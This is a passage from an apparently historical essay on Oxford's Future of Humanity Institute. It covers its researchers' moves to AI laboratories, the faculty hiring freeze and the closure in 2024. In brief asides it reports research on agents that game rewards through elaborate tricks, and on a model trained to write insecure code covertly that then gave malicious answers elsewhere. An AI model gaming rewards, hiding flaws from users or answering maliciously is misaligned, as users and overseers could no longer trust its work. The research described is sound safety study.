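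In mid-2023 OpenAI put Leike and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever in charge of a "Superalignment" team. AXRP's *24* (2023), an episode of a podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, an FHI intern in 2016, describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI system about as good as a person at alignment research and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Leike resigned less than a year later, writing that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. He now co-leads a team there that is pursuing the same plan by trying to align an automated alignment researcher.

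### The interns, and Farquhar

Like Leike, Saunders went to OpenAI, where he was the first author of a 2022 paper, written with Leike and others, on models that criticise summaries. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and the method was a small-scale example of recursive reward modelling. Here the model helped the human supervisor, whom Saunders had tried to replace with a program in *Trial without Error*. He resigned in February 2024, and that September he told a United States Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about very capable AI.

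Sastry was one of many co-authors on the GPT-3 paper in 2020. He later moved towards governance and was first author on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues that governments can regulate advanced AI through its chips, because chips are easy to count and only a few companies can make the best ones.

Farquhar moved from policy to machine learning. At DeepMind he led a 2025 paper on agents that find elaborate tricks for earning reward. Its remedy is to train the agent to look only one step ahead, while an overseer judges whether each step is good in the long run. The agent then has no reason to take a step whose only use is to set up a later trick.

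Lyle has studied why neural networks gradually lose their ability to learn new things. This basic research is valuable to anyone who trains large networks, so her position is hard to count as a gain for AI safety in particular.

### The strategy researchers

At FHI in 2017, Brundage began a paper on agreements that AI developers could verify and enforce. He later led policy research at OpenAI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AI as capable as people, and that he wanted to publish with fewer constraints. His new non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes outside audits of AI companies.

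Dafoe now directs DeepMind's work on frontier safety and governance. Leung worked on governance at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI companies' models. In 2025 the prime minister made her his adviser on AI.

### The three who did not join a laboratory

None of FHI's three main technical researchers of 2017 went to a leading AI company. Ough reports that Armstrong became chief mathematician of a start-up he co-founded to develop fundamentally safe AI. Drexler continued to write about AI governance and strategy.

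While still in Oxford, Evans helped create TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. He later founded the research group Truthful AI. In 2025 he and his colleagues further trained one of OpenAI's models to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Many people at AI companies followed up on this finding. Evans's group had no model or data centre of its own and did the training through a service that OpenAI sells to anyone.

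### Training ground or drain?

In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Leike said that one attraction of a large laboratory was the chance to watch projects such as AlphaGo and its successors unfold. He also said that DeepMind's safety team was mainly short of people with doctorates in machine learning. Pay also differed, because FHI had to pay its recruits according to Oxford's salary scales.

Computing power mattered less in 2017 than it does now. FHI's interns could train agents on Atari games, much as DeepMind and OpenAI did in their paper on human preferences, but no philosophy faculty could have trained GPT-3. Evans's later work shows that outsiders can still make important discoveries about such a model, though only if the company that owns it allows the experiment.

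Farquhar warned that the moves from FHI and MIRI might have raised measured spending much more than output. But in a footnote to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, he said that a researcher at DeepMind might be ten times as valuable as the same person elsewhere. Leike's career gives some support to the footnote, because people who worked for the company that sold the models were able to put their method into those models, while a paper from Oxford might have waited years for somebody to adopt it.

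However, researchers who influenced a method did not necessarily influence the company that used it. Saunders, Leike and Brundage all left OpenAI within nine months of one another in 2024, and Saunders and Leike said publicly that they did not trust its priorities.

Farquhar also thought that a few large teams could easily keep in touch with one another, but that their researchers might talk less to people elsewhere because they had enough colleagues in the building. FHI's seminars with DeepMind were one way to counter this, and they depended on somebody in Oxford having technical work to present.

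FHI's interns are better described as people it trained than as people it lost. Leike advised anyone who wanted his kind of job to publish a paper before applying for a doctorate, and an FHI internship was a way to do that. Abel and Saunders each became the first author of a paper on human supervision. But FHI chose interns who already wanted such careers, and some would have reached the same laboratories without it. Leike had a strong record before he arrived, including a paper with a DeepMind researcher, so six months in Oxford can't have made much difference to his prospects.

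The argument that FHI "lost" researchers rests mainly on Leike, whom it had hired as a researcher and did not quickly replace. Oxford's rules made replacing him harder. Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, and its technical group lacked a senior computer scientist. But FHI never expected most of its staff to stay. It gave them contracts of two or three years, partly because the university made it so hard to dismiss anyone, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30 per cent were offered an extension. An institute run this way can withstand a steady loss of people to industry as long as it can keep hiring.

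### The hiring freeze

FHI continued to grow for a few years. It used the large Open Philanthropy award of 2018 to start a two-year programme for young researchers, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, and scholarships for doctoral students. Its staff reached about 40, and by October 2019 there were desks in every corner of the office.

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Ough, who interviewed many of those involved, dates the hiring freeze to late that year and attributes it to the university. Negotiations occasionally lifted the freeze, but much of the 2018 award remained unspent because FHI could not appoint the people the award was meant to fund. From then on, FHI was unlikely to be able to replace anyone who left.

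The governance group, by then FHI's largest team, left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Within about a year of the freeze, FHI had lost the part of its AI work that had grown fastest since 2017. By June 2022, the number of staff at FHI was back to its 2017 level.

FHI's members blamed the faculty. They had a joke unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it had once taken to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay for a larger version of FHI's Covid forecasting project, but the university's procedures made the money too difficult to accept, so the project was never expanded.

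The university also had complaints about FHI. Ough reports that staff used Gmail instead of the official email system, travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a guest's forgotten SIM card. These lapses were minor, but FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Nick Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly and had neglected relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

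Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics. FHI's supporters usually give that admission too little weight. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future, belonged to the same faculty and was still open when FHI closed. The comparison is imperfect because the Global Priorities Institute was more conventional and its work was easier for other academics to recognise, but the faculty's rules alone can't explain why it outlasted FHI.

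In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, with an apology, after learning that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Meanwhile, FHI's senior staff had looked for ways to save the institute, including appointing a separate chief executive, moving to the physics department or one of the colleges, and leaving Oxford altogether. Some were reluctant to give up the university's name, and none of the plans succeeded.

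Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. According to Bostrom, it said it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI, and the university told him that the email had played no part. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who came to ask for his computer back.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In a statement, Oxford acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" and said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work. One of them is Ord, who studies AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which had funded FHI's first three years.
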